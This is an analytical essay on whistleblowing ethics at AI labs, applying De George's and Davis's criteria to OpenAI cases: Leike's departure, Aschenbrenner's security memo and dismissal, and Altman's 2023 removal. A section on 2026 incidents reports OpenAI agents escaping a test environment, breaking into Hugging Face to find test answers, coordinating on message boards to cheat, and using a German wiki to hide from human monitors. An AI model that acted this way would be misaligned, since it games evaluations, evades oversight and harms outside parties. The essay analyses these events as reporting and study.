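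In a July 2024 letter, five senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour the pledge and, if not, what share of its computing power went to safety research (U.S. Senate, 2024). NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would keep its promise to allocate 20% to "safety-related research" over multiple years. This category is broader than the one in the announcement because it includes work on making ChatGPT safer, which OpenAI had described in 2023 as separate from the new team's work.

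OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, a limit that is easy to overlook. The senators asked instead about a fifth of its computing resources. If a company's computing power grows tenfold (an invented figure), a fifth of the old amount is only 2% of the new one. OpenAI seems to have broken the promise as the team understood it, and as most readers would have, but nobody outside the company can show that it broke the literal wording.

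### Jan Leike's resignation

Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, announced his departure on Tuesday 14 May 2024, within hours of Sutskever's announcement. His whole post was "I resigned" (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*). He explained why on Friday, writing that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", until they "reached a breaking point" (reported by Goldman and Kahn).

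Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes more of the thread. Leike called building machines smarter than people "an inherently dangerous endeavor". He thought OpenAI should put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including their security, monitoring and alignment, and feared it was not on course to get these right. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes "struggling for compute".

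The shortage of computing power was the only concrete fact in Leike's statement that outsiders did not already know. The statement therefore counts as whistleblowing, but only barely, because Leike gave no figures. The people who spoke to Kahn a few days later are clearer examples. They described budgets and refusals, and they spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their vested equity, the company shares they had already earned.

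Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered on Saturday in a joint post. They thanked Leike, wrote that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy", and accepted that safety requirements might delay releases. According to Silicon Republic, they also credited OpenAI with raising awareness of the risks and opportunities of AGI. Kahn describes the post as favouring tests of the models now in development over theoretical work on making much more powerful ones safe. That is a real disagreement with Leike about how to do safety research, and someone who agrees with Altman and Brockman may think the chips were better used elsewhere. But that would have been a reason to withdraw the pledge openly, and neither Kahn nor Axios reports any reply about the chips.

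The two leaders of the team gave the public opposite impressions in the same week. Sutskever wrote that he was "confident" OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. Departing executives have reasons to be polite, so his statement is weak evidence against Leike's, but an outsider in May 2024 had no good way to choose between them.

Rosie Campbell later gave Leike's complaint some support under oath. Elon Musk's lawyers called her as a witness in his lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, and The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she testified the company had become less focused on research and more on commercial products. She thought OpenAI would have difficulty achieving its mission without the kind of work that the disbanded safety teams had done. The newspaper does not report any testimony from her about the 20%.

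### A harm or a wrong

A broken promise about computing power does not itself injure anyone. To meet De George's first condition, Leike would have to argue that less computing power meant less research, that less research made a loss of control more likely, and that a loss of control would be a disaster. Each step is plausible, but the argument does not make the disaster any more certain.

Davis's theory doesn't depend on those steps. If OpenAI let the public believe that it was devoting a fifth of its computing power to the problem while it refused the team's requests, it was misleading people with the help of some of its staff. Leike's part was larger than most. OpenAI had named him in the announcement, which also invited researchers to apply for jobs, and as long as he stayed and kept quiet, his reputation made the promise more credible. On Davis's account, that gave him a duty to disclose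 the truth even if superintelligence never arrives.

| Complaint | De George's first condition | Davis's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Possible catastrophe | Met only on a loose reading of "likely" | No duty unless the company is doing wrong and the insider's work contributes |
| Present weakness | Met if somebody will probably exploit it and do serious damage | A duty if leaving the weakness unrepaired is wrong, for instance because the company claims to be secure |
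| Broken promise | Not met by the breach alone | A duty for staff whose work helps to keep up the false impression |

The theories can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose a lab keeps all its promises and takes every precaution known to its field, but still has a fair chance of causing a catastrophe. De George's first condition may well permit an employee to go public. Under Davis's theory, the employee has no duty to do so unless building the system is itself wrong, which people in the field dispute.

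Davis's account has its own problem with promises, because Kenyon's paraphrase of it sets no minimum for how serious the wrong must be. Read literally, it would require staff to expose a company that broke a promise about free lunches. The natural fix is to consider what the promise was for. OpenAI's pledge was important because the company offered it as part of its answer to a risk of extinction. The possible harm then matters again, but it no longer has to be likely, as long as the company gave people reason to think it was guarding against it.

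### A small chance of very many deaths

An obvious way to fix De George's condition is to multiply the probability of a harm by its size. In an invented example, an engineer knows of a product fault that is 99% certain to kill five people, and a researcher at an AI company believes a planned system has a one in 10,000 chance of killing 100 million.

| Danger (invented numbers) | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
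|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty product | 99% | 5 | 4.95 |
| AI catastrophe | 1 in 10,000 | 100 million | 10,000 |

If the harm has to be likely, only the engineer may go public. If the test is expected deaths, the researcher's case is about 2,000 times as strong as the engineer's. The second test has some merit, because most people would want to hear about a one in 10,000 chance of losing 100 million lives, and it is hard to defend a rule that keeps the researcher silent because the disaster probably won't happen.

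Critics object that, under this multiplication, any fear meets the condition if the imagined disaster is big enough. The researcher's danger matches the engineer's if its probability is at least 4.95 divided by 100 million, or about one in 20 million. If the disaster would kill all eight billion people alive, one in 1.6 billion is enough. No one can tell a probability of one in 1.6 billion from one a thousand times smaller, so anyone who can describe the end of the world would meet the condition. Philosophers call the extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary unarmed mugger who gets the victim's wallet by promising an astronomically large reward.

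Uncomfortably, the multiplication would also nearly always rank extinction above discrimination, scams and lost jobs, however good the evidence for those harms. The critics Axios cites in its report on Leike's departure think these are the real dangers of AI and regard doomsday scenarios as unrealistic.

One problem with the table is that it doesn't show how much of the danger a disclosure would remove, which is what an insider needs to know. If going public has a 60% chance of forcing a recall in time, the engineer saves about three people on average. If it has a one in 1,000 chance of ending the danger from AI, the researcher saves ten. The researcher's figure is still larger, but by a factor of about three instead of 2,000, and it is smaller than the engineer's if the chance is one in 10,000.

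A disclosure may also make things worse, for example by letting a less careful competitor take the lead. A one in 1,000 chance that it doubles the danger would mean ten more deaths on average, which cancels out the ten lives saved. With probabilities this small, one can nearly always construct an equally speculative argument for the opposite conclusion. Multiplying the probability of a harm by its size is a reasonable way to compare dangers only when there is evidence for them.

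### "Substantial and specific" danger

Whistleblower law already protects warnings about harm that may never happen. The US Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers government employees, protects warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, write that federal law has used this standard for decades and that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. They are advocates who want Congress to extend the standard to AI companies, as several current proposals would. Most private-sector workers are still protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing.

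A standard can instead set a minimum size for the harm. According to Sayidali and colleagues, California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, protects safety disclosures only if the risk is of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The fault in the engineer's case, which is almost certain to kill five people, would fall below that threshold.

Requiring the danger to be specific answers much of the objection that insiders' fears are speculative. An insider has to identify the system or practice, explain how it could hurt people, and give some evidence, but does not have to quantify the danger. A warning that a named lab's security would not stop a thief from copying a particular model qualifies, while a fear that somebody may one day build a machine that kills everyone does not. But new dangers are harder to describe in detail than familiar ones, so the standard may exclude the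 earliest warnings, which would be the most useful.

Leike's warning falls somewhere in between. He named a company, a team and the resource it lacked, but refusing the team's request for chips would harm the public only if superintelligence arrived, the research would have worked, and no other team did it instead. Still, OpenAI could hardly dismiss his concern as far-fetched, because it had written in 2023 that superintelligence might arrive this decade, that it might cause human extinction, and that nobody knew how to control it.

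The test is what Leike could reasonably believe, even if outsiders reject OpenAI's statements. According to Axios, the fiercest sceptics in 2024 thought that building ever larger models would never lead to anything like AGI. Leike, however, had the company's own assessment, years of work on the problem and direct knowledge of the budget. His warning did not describe a harm that was likely in De George's sense, but the danger it described was substantial and just about specific, which should be enough to meet this condition for permissible whistleblowing.

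### What the incidents of 2026 add

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were searching for the test answers, Fortune (2026) reported. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose AI was responsible, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that the models were its own, one of them unreleased. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson calling the incident "unprecedented".

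Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 AI agents had worked together on a message board to cheat on the test and that about 700 had joined the attack, according to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026). An OpenAI team had already noticed message-board activity in late May. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) likewise reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

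Another group of OpenAI's agents used a little-visited German wiki as a message board for about two months, exchanging advice on cheating and on hiding from human monitors. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters revealed it. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers pressured anyone.

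These incidents support the warnings about loss of control because they show that a leading lab's models can leave the environment where the lab put them, pursue a goal by means it never approved, attack an outside company in the process, and go on for weeks before the lab understands what is happening. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses misalignment in training and evaluation as part of the explanation. Leike had listed security, monitoring and alignment among the areas that needed more effort.

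These incidents are much weaker evidence for the prediction of extinction. OpenAI says the models were fixed on "a rather narrow testing goal", which is far from seeking power over people. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) adds that such abilities show particularly when the safeguards against them have been removed. Incidents like these would happen whether AI's misbehavior is containable or leading to disaster, so they do little to show which is the case. The outside researchers might have learned more, but Nolan reports that OpenAI limited their review to roughly the week of the breach and gave them only a few days at its offices.

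The incidents also do not show that giving the Superalignment team 20% of OpenAI's computing power would have prevented them. The team was studying how to control systems much smarter than people, and its methods might not have helped with agents that cheat on tests. Staff had already seen signs of trouble, and the failure to act on them looks more like a management problem than a shortage of research.

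None of this changes whether Leike was justified in 2024, when he could point to no such incident. His belief would have been just as reasonable if the following two years had passed quietly. Later evidence can matter under Davis's theory, however, because it requires the insider's beliefs to be true. In this case, it must be true that OpenAI was doing wrong and that Leike's work contributed. On these points, the *New Yorker*'s figure of 1% to 2% is better evidence than anything that happened at Hugging Face.

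An employee who understood the message-board activity in late May 2026 would have had a far easier case to make than Leike did, because they could have named the models, the test and the behaviour, and warned of an attack that was weeks away. Sayidali and colleagues use a similar example, in which an employee foresees the Hugging Face risk and tells a government body. They conclude that it is unclear whether existing law would protect that employee.

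## Reporting inside first: the OpenAI security memo

Under De George's criteria, a worker who knows of a serious danger must tell their superiors, and then exhaust the company's other internal channels, before going public. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's Superalignment team, took his worries about the company's security to executives and then to directors in 2023. He says the human resources department gave him a formal warning for writing to the directors, and that this warning later led to his dismissal. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for leaking, and denies that his concerns were the reason.

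Most of the details come only from Aschenbrenner. He gave them in June 2024 in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who introduced him as a friend. He was publishing a long essay on AI and rivalry with China that day and starting an investment firm, so he had reason to protect his reputation. But he gave specifics that OpenAI could have contradicted, such as what he had removed from a document before sharing it, and he admitted some faults.

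### From the memo to the warning

Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI's new Superalignment team in 2023. Sometime that year he wrote an internal memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets, the methods a rival would need to train a similar model. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of the company's leaders, who mostly told him it was helpful.

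A few weeks later, he says, OpenAI had a major security incident. He did not say what happened, but it worried him enough to send the memo to a couple of directors. Within days he learned that executives were very unhappy with him, apparently because the board had started pressing them about security.

HR then gave him an official warning. By his account, the HR official told him that it was racist to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party, and that the memo was unconstructive. HR may have had a legitimate concern, but nobody can tell without reading the memo. Federal and California law forbid OpenAI to keep people out of jobs because of their nationality, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, a reprint of a *New York Times* report from July 2024. HR was right to object if the memo proposed treating Chinese colleagues as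 suspects, but the objection was absurd if the memo said only that a foreign intelligence service might want the weights.

Aschenbrenner concedes that he probably wasn't at his most diplomatic. In *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025), a current OpenAI researcher found his readiness to antagonise senior people alarming, and a former employee called him "a bit abrasive". Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI at the same time, remembered the same forcefulness as a virtue, because Aschenbrenner had taken up a neglected proposal of Aaronson's and pushed it. An employer may reasonably speak to someone about their manner, but Aschenbrenner says the warning was for sharing the memo with the board.

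### The dismissal

In the spring of 2024, a lawyer took Aschenbrenner aside for a conversation that he says soon became adversarial. The lawyer asked what he thought about progress in AI, how secure AGI would need to be, and whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing when the board tried to remove Sam Altman the previous November. The company then talked to a couple of his colleagues, went through his files and messages, and fired him.

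OpenAI told employees that Aschenbrenner had leaked information. He says it made other allegations to him directly. It said he had been unforthcoming in the investigation, because he could not at first remember who had received a document he had shared. It also disliked that he had talked to outside researchers, including someone at a think tank, about his view that AGI would become a government project. He had already received a warning over the memo, which he says the company called "the reason this is a firing and not a warning".

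That July, OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the *New York Times* that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation".

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. If OpenAI normally gives a warning for a first offence and dismisses people for a second, it could be true both that the company dismissed Aschenbrenner for leaking and that he would have kept his job if he had never written to the directors. His version of the reason, if he has quoted it correctly, should carry more weight in judging whether the company punished him for the memo. Employees thinking of writing to the board need to know what could happen to them if they do, whatever the official grounds.

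Evidence from other people is thin and mixed. The Information, which broke the story, reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking, and that it was unclear what they had leaked. The dismissals followed an internal investigation, according to Silicon UK's summary of the story. The second firing suggests that OpenAI was looking for leaks generally, not just for an excuse to fire the memo's author. OpenAI had also promoted Aschenbrenner a few months before it fired him, which is odd if executives were already determined to punish him.

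But The Information also described him as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the attempt to remove Altman. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* notes that he was one of very few employees who did not sign the letter calling for Altman's return. He may therefore have lost his job mainly for not supporting Altman, and the *New York Times* reported that he considered his dismissal politically motivated. SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI* calls the memo a more likely cause than the leak, but this is its writer's opinion and adds no evidence.

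| Step | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|
| Memo on security, 2023 | Aschenbrenner; OpenAI confirms that he raised concerns |
| Copies to colleagues and some leaders | Aschenbrenner |
| Major security incident a few weeks later | Aschenbrenner |
| Copy to a couple of directors | Aschenbrenner; the *New York Times* also reported that the memo went to the board |
| Warning from HR | Aschenbrenner |
| Questions about loyalty | Aschenbrenner; The Information reported an investigation but not the questions |
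| Dismissal for alleged leaking, April 2024 | Aschenbrenner, OpenAI and The Information |

### The document that OpenAI called a leak

The document Aschenbrenner allegedly leaked was separate from the memo. A couple of months after OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, he spent a day writing down ideas about the preparedness, safety and security measures the company would need on the way to AGI. He shared the file from his work account with three outside researchers and asked for comments, which he says people at OpenAI did all the time.

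He says he first checked the document for anything sensitive and removed a reference to a future computing cluster. The copy he shared outside OpenAI still linked to some internal slides, but the researchers could not open the link. When he pressed OpenAI to say what was confidential, it cited a line about planning for AGI by 2027-2028 and not setting timelines for preparedness.

Aschenbrenner replied that the line about planning for AGI by 2027-2028 gave nothing away, because the Superalignment announcement had already set out a four-year planning horizon, which ended in 2027. This answer is good but incomplete. The four years were the time OpenAI gave itself for a research project, and the announcement forecast only that superintelligence could arrive within the decade. A company plan for AGI by 2027-2028 is more definite than that. The line was Aschenbrenner's opinion if he was saying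 what he thought OpenAI should plan for, but company information if he was reporting what executives had decided. Even then it was hardly secret, since he says Altman made similar remarks in public all the time.

*Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) repeated a more damaging claim from The Information, that OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner for allegedly leaking to journalists. Aschenbrenner says that when employees asked what the leak was, OpenAI mentioned only the three researchers. OpenAI has not named any journalist.

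Goldman reports another allegation, that Aschenbrenner told Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, how many AI chips OpenAI had. Several researchers said this happened at a holiday party, and two of them said they had overheard it. Both men deny it, and Goldman says it had nothing to do with Aschenbrenner's dismissal. If it happened, it weakens his defence of the document, which relies on his own judgement of what was sensitive.

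Sharing the document was not whistleblowing, because Aschenbrenner was asking for comments on his ideas, not accusing anyone, and the three researchers could not make OpenAI change anything. De George's criteria therefore don't apply, and the sharing is an ordinary matter of confidentiality. The memo does not excuse it, because raising a serious concern does not give an employee the right to share other documents.

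The law also treats the two documents differently. According to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, explained on X that California generally protects whistleblowers from dismissal when they report to the government, law enforcement or someone inside the company, but not when they go to private third parties or the press. Only the memo went to a recipient covered by this rule. That alone would not have protected Aschenbrenner, since the law usually also requires the report to concern particular kinds of wrongdoing, and poor security may not be one of them. But a company that wanted to punish Aschenbrenner for the memo would have been wise to cite the other document instead. A company that was honestly upset about that document would have cited it too, so the official reason does little to settle the dispute.

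### The breach of early 2023

OpenAI's security had already failed at least once. Early in 2023, a hacker broke into the company's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The *New York Times* learned this from two people who knew about the incident and spoke anonymously because the information was sensitive.

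Executives told employees about the breach at a meeting in San Francisco in April 2023 and also told the board, according to Silicon UK's *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents*. OpenAI later confirmed this in an email to Jackson (2024), quoted in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, and said it had found and fixed the underlying problem. The public did not learn of the breach for more than a year.

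The two sources said executives decided against a public announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The executives also did not contact the FBI or other law enforcement, according to the sources. They took the hacker for a private person, knew of no ties to any foreign state, and so saw no threat to national security.

The reason for not telling the public is somewhat persuasive. A company often announces a breach so that its customers can protect themselves, and here they had nothing to protect. The reason for not telling the FBI is weaker. A private thief can sell what they steal, and the lack of known ties means only that OpenAI had not found any. The FBI is much better able than an AI company to find out who was behind an attack.

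SecurityWeek calls the breach relatively insignificant, assuming it was no worse than OpenAI told its employees. That is probably fair, since discussions among engineers are worth much less than the model weights. But according to The Star, the news made some employees fear that China or another adversary could steal the company's technology, and led to questions about how seriously OpenAI was treating security. Aschenbrenner was evidently not the only person there with such doubts.

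### One incident or two

The *New York Times* wrote that Aschenbrenner sent his memo to the board after the breach of early 2023, and that he had alluded to this breach in his interview with Patel. Morris went further, writing that the breach "led" him to send it. OpenAI disputed Aschenbrenner's description of the incident. In the fuller version of its statement, printed by Silicon UK, it said it had dealt with the breach and told the board "before he joined the company". But Aschenbrenner spoke of an incident that occurred a few weeks after he wrote the memo, when he already worked at OpenAI.

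These accounts cannot all describe the same event, because a breach that ended before Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI could not have followed a memo he wrote as an employee. It could be the same breach only if he joined and circulated the memo by early 2023, months before OpenAI announced the team he joined, and if OpenAI's statement is false. He could instead have got the order wrong and written the memo after hearing about the old breach. But then it is hard to see why the breach would have sent him to the directors, who already knew about it.

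It is much more likely that there were two incidents, the breach of early 2023 and another, probably in the second half of that year, that nobody has publicly identified. In that case, the *New York Times* was right that the memo came after the breach but wrong about which incident Aschenbrenner meant in the interview. A footnote to Patel's transcript fits this reading. It corrects an earlier link in the text, saying the linked item was not the security incident Aschenbrenner meant, but does not identify the right one.

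If there were two incidents, OpenAI's rebuttal that it had told the board about the first breach doesn't show that it told the board about the second, or that the memo was wrong. But Aschenbrenner's case also becomes harder to check. The incident he gives as his reason for approaching the directors has no other witness, so an outsider cannot confirm how bad it was, or even that it took place.

### What the criteria make of it

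By Aschenbrenner's account, he met De George's second criterion, since some of the company's leaders had the memo weeks before any director saw it. The *New York Times* mentions only the board, so he may have bypassed his managers. Even that might not have been much of a breach of protocol, because one of the directors he approached may have been his own superior. He didn't name them, but Sutskever co-led his team and sat on the board for most of 2023.

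The third criterion applies when a worker's immediate superiors haven't dealt with the concern satisfactorily. The leaders who read the memo had been polite about it, and Aschenbrenner says they regularly told him that security was the company's top priority. But he also says that something else came first whenever security required serious money or a sacrifice elsewhere. A few weeks is a short time for a company to repair its defences, and a director could fairly have asked why he hadn't given the executives longer if there had been no second incident. After that incident, he could reasonably have seen waiting as the greater risk.

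One employee cannot convene a board or make it act, but can inform some of its members, as Aschenbrenner did. If he is right that the directors then pressed executives about security, the channel worked as De George intended, at least for the company. Aschenbrenner didn't claim to have written to every director, but the textbook asks workers to go as far as the board only where that is necessary and possible. It would be unreasonable to expect him to contact the rest after he received an official warning for contacting two.

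The memo needed little justification because it stayed inside the company. The criteria matter more for his public comments in June 2024, when he described the security he had found at OpenAI. By then he had met the second criterion, and the third as far as one employee could.

Whether the danger was serious enough is more debatable. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told the *New York Times* that summer that if someone else owned her company's latest technology, it would probably not be hugely harmful to society. The graver danger was the theft of later, more capable models. But strong security takes time to build, so a warning that came only when the models were dangerous would come too late. Aschenbrenner did not reveal in his interview how a thief might get in.

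| If the facts are these | Aschenbrenner and the criteria | OpenAI's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| HR warned him for writing to directors, and the warning turned a lesser penalty into dismissal | Second met; third met as far as one employee can | Punished him twice for using an internal channel |
| HR warned him for writing to directors, but the document alone led to the dismissal | The same | Punished him once, with the warning |
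| HR warned him about his manner, and the document alone led to the dismissal | The same | No retaliation, although dismissal may still have been harsh |
| He went to directors without first telling his managers | Second not met at that stage; third met only in part | A mild warning might be defensible |

The date of the incident does not change these findings much. If the only incident was the breach of early 2023, the directors already knew about it, but they may not have known that one of the company's researchers thought it was still badly protected. But his case for going to them so soon would be weaker, because no new event would have made the matter urgent.

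The verdict on OpenAI changes most from row to row. The company's published denial concerns the dismissal. Bourgeois said the company disagreed with many of his claims, but her statement did not address the warning from HR. An assessor should therefore treat the warning as probable but unproven, and the link between the memo and the dismissal as less certain.

### Whether an employee could have known

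If OpenAI gave Aschenbrenner a warning as he describes, he was able to raise his concern with the people at the top, but the company then punished him for doing so. Assessors often ask whether an insider who went public could have used an internal channel instead, such as writing to the board, and count it against them if so. They should also ask what would have happened to the insider for using it. If the likely result was a warning from the company, there is little reason to blame the insider for not using the channel, unless the danger could wait and the penalty was small.

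Aschenbrenner had little warning that the board was unsafe to approach. Executives had mostly praised the memo. Patel told him it was strange to treat the directors as outsiders, since the board was supposed to make sure that OpenAI followed its mission. An employee in that position can look for a written policy that allows staff to contact directors, and can find out whether the people who decide on discipline answer to the executives the complaint is about. The second matters more, because directors who welcome a report may not hear about the punishment until it is over. Asking a manager whether it's safe to write to the board is less useful, since doing so reveals the plan.

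The best evidence of how a company treats internal reports is what happened to the last person who made one. Companies rarely publish this, and someone who left under an agreement not to criticise the company may be unable to discuss it. Aschenbrenner could talk because he refused to sign such an agreement, although refusing meant giving up equity.

Once he had shown the memo to colleagues and executives, reporting anonymously could not have protected him, because any copy later sent to a director would have identified him. De George's second criterion makes this problem hard to avoid, because workers who tell their superiors first have usually identified themselves before they reach the board. Where retaliation is a real possibility, an employee has a fair reason to send an anonymous report to the board first, and an assessor shouldn't fault them for not going to a manager.

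Using an officially approved channel may not protect an employee either. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's review of the Hugging Face attack. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports his claim that the company told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said that OpenAI's reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email, and that the company had given her this access for recruiting. In a joint letter, the three said that such abrupt dismissals were making their former colleagues afraid to speak.

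OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its rules on handling information, and it did not link the dismissals to METR. Bullock sensibly declined to take a side because he did not know what the three had shared or with whom. The same caution applies to Aschenbrenner, because in both cases OpenAI accused safety staff of mishandling information without publishing enough for outsiders to judge whether the offence was serious.

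Part of the practical risk for an employee comes from everything else they have written. OpenAI's search of Aschenbrenner's files found a document more than six months old and a message to a friendly colleague of about the same age. Few people who discuss their work freely could be sure of passing such a search. Before taking a complaint to the board, an employee would be wise to get the limits on any outside contact in writing and check what they have already shared.

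Aschenbrenner's experience also bears on what later insiders had to do. Delmas excused Snowden from trying the official channels because earlier NSA whistleblowers had suffered for using them. After June 2024, OpenAI staff had one such precedent, which was disputed. That is not enough to excuse them from approaching the board, but it is a good reason to accept an anonymous report, or one made through a lawyer, as an honest attempt to use official channels.

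## When the board is the last internal channel: OpenAI in November 2023

De George asks a worker to take a concern as far as the board of directors before going public. At OpenAI in 2023, complaints about the chief executive, Sam Altman, reached the board, and the directors used their strongest power and dismissed him. He was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats. Later insiders had to decide whether reporting to the board was still worthwhile.

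### A board that relied on the people it oversaw

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. It set up a for-profit business in 2018 and moved nearly all its staff there, but the nonprofit's board stayed in charge, according to O'Brien (2023) in *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*. The directors had a duty to put the safety of humanity ahead of the company's success, and even its survival, as Farrow and Marantz (2026) explain in *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*, their investigation for the *New Yorker*. In November 2023 the board had six members: three who worked for OpenAI (Altman, chairman Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever) and three who did not (Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner).

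Much of what the public knows about the dismissal comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. The witnesses testified under oath, but Musk runs a rival AI company and his lawyers wanted to make Altman look dishonest. The Mendocino Voice reports that one of their paid experts, former Columbia Law School dean David Schizer, described the role of a nonprofit's board. He said the board leaves management to the officers, but it chooses and evaluates the chief executive and may dismiss one who is not advancing the mission.

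The directors needed reliable information, and most of theirs came from Altman and his managers. Toner testified that she learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). McCauley similarly testified that the directors had no "high degree of confidence" in what managers told them (TechCrunch, *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*). A board in that position can learn of a problem only if someone inside the company bypasses the chief executive.

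### What Murati and Sutskever gave the directors

Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had first complained to Altman. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, describes a document from September 2022 in which Murati wrote that constant panic over projects and goals was creating "chaos and churn". She asked Altman to bring any worries about her work to her directly. She had therefore met De George's second criterion, telling a superior, more than a year before the board acted.

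Sutskever gave his account in a sworn pretrial deposition in October 2025, partly public as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. He said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but it did not seem feasible until several directors left and the majority was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam". He talked to the three outside directors, and one or all of them asked him for screenshots. He then wrote a 52-page memo alleging that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and set them against one another. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

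Farrow and Marantz, who reviewed the memos, put the material at about seventy pages, probably counting both memos. It included images taken with a phone, apparently to avoid detection on company devices. Sutskever sent the memos as disappearing messages, and only to the outside directors. He thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear".

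Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. OpenAI's lawyer went through the memo and asked Sutskever what he had checked. He had written, for example, that the startup incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after hearing it from a colleague, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap. He also didn't speak to several other people the memo named, and said it "didn't occur to me". He had suggested that the directors talk to some of them, but did not know whether anyone had. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

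Murati may still have been right. She repeated the substance of her complaints under oath, and Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports her testimony that Altman was at times deceptive with her and others. But the directors had fewer independent sources than a 52-page memo suggests. Sutskever also assembled the case against Altman and then voted on it, two roles that a fair process would keep separate.

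Murati fits the definition of a whistleblower better than Sutskever does, because she had no vote on the board. But she told Farrow and Marantz that the board had asked her for feedback and she had given it, and an executive needs very little justification for answering a director's questions.

### The reported letter about a breakthrough

A few days after the dismissal, Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI researchers had written to the board beforehand to warn of an AI breakthrough. Within hours, The Verge, also citing an unnamed person, reported that the board never received such a letter. Office of Senator Warren (2024) later cited the Reuters article in a letter to Altman as evidence that the directors had acted partly out of concern about "commercializing advances before understanding the consequences".

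Later evidence fits the denial better. In testimony that Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) quote in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, Toner said there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. A later review by a law firm found that the pace of development had not prompted the decision. Some researchers may still have written a letter that never arrived. That would be a serious failure of the channel, but nobody has produced the letter, and an assessor should not count it for or against the directors.

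### Candour and safety

The directors announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them. They did not mention any danger from OpenAI's technology. Several kinds of complaints have become public since then.

| Complaint | Who described it in testimony | What it concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Altman did not tell the board before releasing ChatGPT | Toner, McCauley | Candour |
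| He did not disclose possible conflicts of interest | McCauley | Candour |
| He falsely told a director that McCauley wanted Toner off the board | McCauley | Candour |
| He set executives against one another | Murati, Sutskever | Management |
| Microsoft used GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's safety board had reviewed it | Rosie Campbell | Safety procedure |
| He gave Murati a false account of whether a new model needed a safety review | Murati | Candour and safety procedure |

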